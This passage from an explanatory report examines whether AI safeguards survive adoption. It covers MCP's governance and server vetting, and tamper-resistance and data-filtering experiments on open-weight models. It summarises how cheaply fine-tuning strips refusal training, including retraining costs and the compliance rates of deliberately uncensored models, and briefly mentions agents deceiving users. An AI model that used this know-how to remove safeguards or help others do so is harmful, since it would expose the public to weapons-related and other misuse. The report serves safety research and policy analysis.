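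For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, new rules, extra platinum seats and additional projects. Bucknall and colleagues found no such veto in two comparable Linux Foundation bodies, including the one for PyTorch. They also found that every MCP core maintainer works for one of the eight platinum companies, despite the rule that positions belong to individuals. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the foundation's technical committee.

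The IETF, by contrast, draws ten people at random each year from its regular participants to choose its leaders. Twenty participants can petition to remove a leader, and another randomly chosen group can then do so by a three-quarters majority. MCP's contributors have no way to remove a lead maintainer. Despite these rules, influence within the IETF is uneven. Companies pay staff to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of its draft documents from 2010 to 2019.

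### Whether anyone could fork it

MCP's licence lets anyone copy and change the specification and the kits. A rival version would still struggle to attract users, and Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition is probably infeasible. Most of the companies that could support a rival already support MCP through the foundation, and more keep joining. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* quotes the foundation's director as saying that "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale".

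The retention condition suggests that developers who use MCP without its safeguards are a greater threat to those safeguards than rival protocols are. A developer can leave the consent prompt out of one application and still connect to every MCP server, keeping the network's full value without having to maintain a separate protocol.

A fork would be much more realistic if several of the largest companies backed it together. If the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all adopted a changed version, server developers would have a strong reason to follow. These companies already meet through the foundation, so they could coordinate more easily than most users, whether to add a safeguard or remove one.

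### Whether central control helps

MCP's small group of maintainers can change the specification quickly. They finalized the contents of the July version on 21 May and released it ten weeks later, whereas the internet's move to IPv6 has been under way for 28 years. If the lead maintainers considered a safeguard essential, they could add it to the specification without first persuading thousands of companies.

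They could equally refuse. Bucknall and colleagues warn that leaders might favour their employers' products or reject a security measure their employers disliked, though the paper doesn't accuse anyone of abusing these powers. Several of those employers make hosts, so they would bear part of the burden of stricter consent rules. The rules might also benefit them, since a serious accident could put customers off agents altogether.

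The internet's history doesn't show which form of governance is safer. Through its open process, the IETF defended forward secrecy when the banks wanted a way around it, but it also dropped the requirement to include IPsec in IPv6 devices. Accountability matters most when leaders are wrong, and nobody else in the MCP project can overrule its lead maintainers if they misjudge a risk.

Most of MCP's security problems so far are in deployed software. The specification had included authorisation for more than a year when Zhou and colleagues published their findings. MCP lacks anyone who checks servers and refuses the unsafe ones, as browsers did with websites without HTTPS.

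Hosts are in the best position to do that. A host can tell at once whether a server requires authentication, and refusing the 40 percent that don't would mostly cut off tests and demonstrations. It could make exceptions for servers that only offer public information. But a host that refused too many servers would risk losing users, as a strict browser would. Bucknall and colleagues suggest gentler steps, such as free tools that scan servers automatically, warnings in the official kits about unverified servers, and purchasing rules that require verification.

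Anthropic's directory for Claude could also help screen servers, since developers who submit one have an incentive to meet Anthropic's conditions. But its entries, which number over 950, cover only a small part of the ecosystem. MCP's official registry is open to far more servers, but its developers postponed scanning the servers' source code and relied on the community to report bad servers.

Gatekeepers would have to check every update to a server, even one that people already trusted. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

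## Open models: experiments on safeguards and surveys of what derived models keep

A gatekeeper can cut off a server after a bad update, but nobody can cut off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Safeguards inside such a model are local features, so under the retention condition they survive only if the burden they place on the adopter is no more than F, which here is the burden of producing a changed copy.

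Most open models rely on refusal training, in which developers teach a model, before releasing it, to decline harmful requests. A modest amount of further training can remove this behavior. Researchers have tried to raise F by training models to resist such changes and by leaving dangerous knowledge out of them.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. It starts with a model that already has a safeguard. In each round, the training program simulates several short attempts to remove the safeguard, measures how far they get, and adjusts the model so that similar attempts will get less far. In simplified form, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

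α × (average of R(attack(θ))) + β × K(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attempt to recover the restricted knowledge, R measures how much of that knowledge the attempt recovered, and K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. The weights α and β set the balance between R and K. The choice of R mattered a lot. One version held the simulated attacker back for a few steps before the attacker quickly recovered, while another held it back for the whole attempt.

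Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and then tried to undo it in up to 26 ways. Most attempts lasted 500 steps (updates to the model's parameters). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions about subjects close to weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 percent.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best rival method, after retraining | TAR, after retraining | Other subjects, before and after adding TAR |
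|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The knowledge mostly stayed hidden, but the model's scores on everything else fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few companies would choose a model that had become so much worse at ordinary tasks, so a framework with this safeguard might never become dominant.

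TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

Outside tests have been harsher. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They then kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer carry them out well is less of a threat.

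On a scale from 0 to 1, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The ordinary Llama model's worst score was 0.88, and TAR reduced this by 0.12. But even before anyone tampered with it, the TAR version scored about 18 percent on a demanding test of general ability, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. About 8 points of the drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. In a few trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to change.

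*TamperBench* measured refusals, where TAR had always been weakest, so it doesn't overturn the better results on restricted knowledge. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams had also found that TAR struggled to withstand retraining and damaged unrelated abilities. The problem extends beyond TAR. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

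Some defences did help against a much weaker attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them for this purpose, it cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. That might stop someone who makes one half-hearted attempt, but not someone who keeps trying.

Adopters can also lose a safeguard by accident. In the same tests, retraining on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company could teach a model about its products and weaken its refusals without meaning to or noticing. The retention condition assumes that adopters remove safeguards only by choice, so it overstates how many will keep this kind.

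### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first searched for technical terms from a list. The stricter version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which removed between 8 and 9 percent of the documents. In the other version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

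The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the limit for safeguards added after training.

Filtering also protects against accidental loss of safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, the filtered models did not learn more about the removed subject. Circuit breaking, a comparison safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working. Most adopters have no interest in biological weapons, so filtering would probably remain effective in nearly all of their models.

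Gaps in a model's knowledge probably last longer than its refusals, because a model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the relevant knowledge. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, which further training can remove. A model trained on filtered data has little of the filtered knowledge to recover, so someone has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

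Data for retraining a model may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues retrained with a research dataset that, together with its test questions and similar sets for other subjects, had cost its makers over $200,000. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something comparable. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one of these retraining runs would cost about $50.

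Suppose the material costs $50,000 and the computing $50. F is then $50,050, almost all of it for the material. If the material is already public and well organised, F falls to $50. If one person retrains the model and publishes the result, F for everyone else is just the effort of downloading it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the material is mostly public. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to make predictions, such as the effect of a mutation. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had almost no effect on other proteins, and the difference grew with model size.

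Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Controlling the data could work, because their models learned little about a removed family of viruses from the families that remained. But keeping scientific data private requires laws or agreements among the institutions that hold it, and the lock-in proposal was meant to avoid needing these.

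### Attempts to improve on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire news article about farming even if only one paragraph is about disease. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to contain much dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

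Their largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than usual on biology and no worse on other subjects. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge a model has already learned.

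In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also chose medicine and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may become more useful as models grow.

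Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in the model's original training. Retraining overcame every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

| Study | Safeguard | Largest model | Retraining | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Trained resistance (TAR) | 8 billion parameters | Hid most restricted knowledge in attempts of about 500 steps | 10.6 points on general questions |
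| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | 6.9 billion | Withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | None found |
| Rathi and Radford | Token filtering | 1.8 billion | Took 13 times as much as unlearning to undo | Slight, in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering of protein data | 3 billion | Undone for under $80 | Almost none |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | Undone after 2.09 million tokens | Small, mostly in biology |

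These results are hard to compare. Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens of further training in one study but failed after 100,000 in another, a 3,000-fold difference. Much of that difference probably comes from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions about a specialised subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, and a model can learn the style of a medical article long before it learns much medicine. Medicine also appears in so many kinds of documents that a filter is bound to miss some of it.

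It is also unclear how the results would change with much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, the retraining needed to undo filtering shrank as a share of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. The leading open models have well over ten times as many parameters as the largest filtered model in these experiments, and they are much better at reasoning, so they might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

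### What filtering cannot cover

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and found that filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, so it complemented filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and access to the text.

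Filtering training data is less useful for agents, because they routinely search the web and read files, where they may find the material that developers left out. A dominant protocol such as MCP makes it easier to connect a model to that material. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if someone can find the information with a simple search, the model adds little. Their reply is less reassuring when the information is spread over hundreds of papers and the model combines it.

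Filtering also works badly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Two other teams trained models on data without toxic material, and these models were sometimes easier to trick than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that developers can filter out precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any text. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. If they are right, filtering can do little about fraud, harassment or an agent that deceives its user.

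They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often increased the models' scores on the test.

Developers also have to decide what to filter out of the training data. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous may help someone else make a vaccine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers haven't established which training material produces which abilities. It recommends using several safeguards together.

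A model can still be trained to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

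### What derived models keep

These experiments measure how hard it is to remove a safeguard, but they can't show how many people do it. To find that out, researchers have to look at the models people publish. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of generative AI model repositories on Hugging Face grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024.

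Many of these models are adapted from others, some of which are themselves adaptations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using their makers' published descriptions. Models in the same family tended to have similar traits. But two models adapted from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people who adapt a model tend to make similar changes.

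Some developers release weights under licences that forbid certain harmful uses. Over successive generations of derived models, licences drifted from restrictive terms toward permissive ones, often in breach of the parent model's terms. The models' documentation also became shorter and relied more on templates. If a developer publishes a warning about a model's weaknesses, people using later models derived from it may never see that warning.

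Developers also drop licence restrictions when they build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In about 35 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed. This doesn't change how the model behaves, and the original terms may still be legally binding. But a licence works much like a signal to later users, who in these cases often can't see the original terms because someone has replaced them.

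*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found about 8,600 repositories of published models whose makers had deliberately weakened their safeguards. The 20 that were tested complied with about 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with about 19 percent for unmodified models.

That is less than half of one percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied, although the two counts used different methods and many repositories on the site don't contain language models. Deliberate removal therefore seems rare among published derivatives. For harms that grow steadily with the number of unprotected systems, this is fairly good news, but for weakest-link harm, the difference between 8,600 such models and 10 hardly matters, because anyone who wants one can download it.

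Like the studies of software forks, these three surveys miss copies that companies keep private. People who modify a model to commit a crime also have good reason not to publish it. The number of repositories is a poor measure of use, since one popular model may have more users than thousands of abandoned ones. None of the surveys checked whether ordinary adaptations had weakened refusals by accident, though the experiments suggest this may be the most common way models lose them.

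Experiments show that refusal training takes few resources to remove, and surveys show that people have removed it thousands of times. Experiments also suggest that the effects of filtering training data should survive ordinary adaptation, but the surveys didn't cover whether they do, or whether anyone has published a model with the missing knowledge restored.

### Why safetensors spread

One safety feature, a file format called safetensors, has caught on at the same sites. For years, developers mostly shared models in a format based on pickle, a tool for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, so someone could hide malicious software in a model. Hugging Face developed safetensors as an alternative. It stores the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions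 to run.

In the retention condition, the cost c of safetensors is close to zero or negative. Developers can convert a model to the format without changing its answers, and large models often load faster. The format protects the person who downloads the file, so users want it for their own sake, and nobody has to persuade them to accept a limit for the benefit of strangers.

Hugging Face also offered automatic conversion for existing models and made safetensors the default in its Transformers library, so many developers adopted the format without deciding to. A widely used open library spread a safeguard that adopters then kept, which is roughly what supporters of the lock-in proposal would hope for.

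It still hasn't replaced pickle, the old format. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Old files remain useful, and if software did not open them, its users would lose access to many models.

Safetensors protects people who download a model from hidden code in the file, but not from what the model itself can do. Someone who has removed a model's refusals can still publish the result in safetensors.
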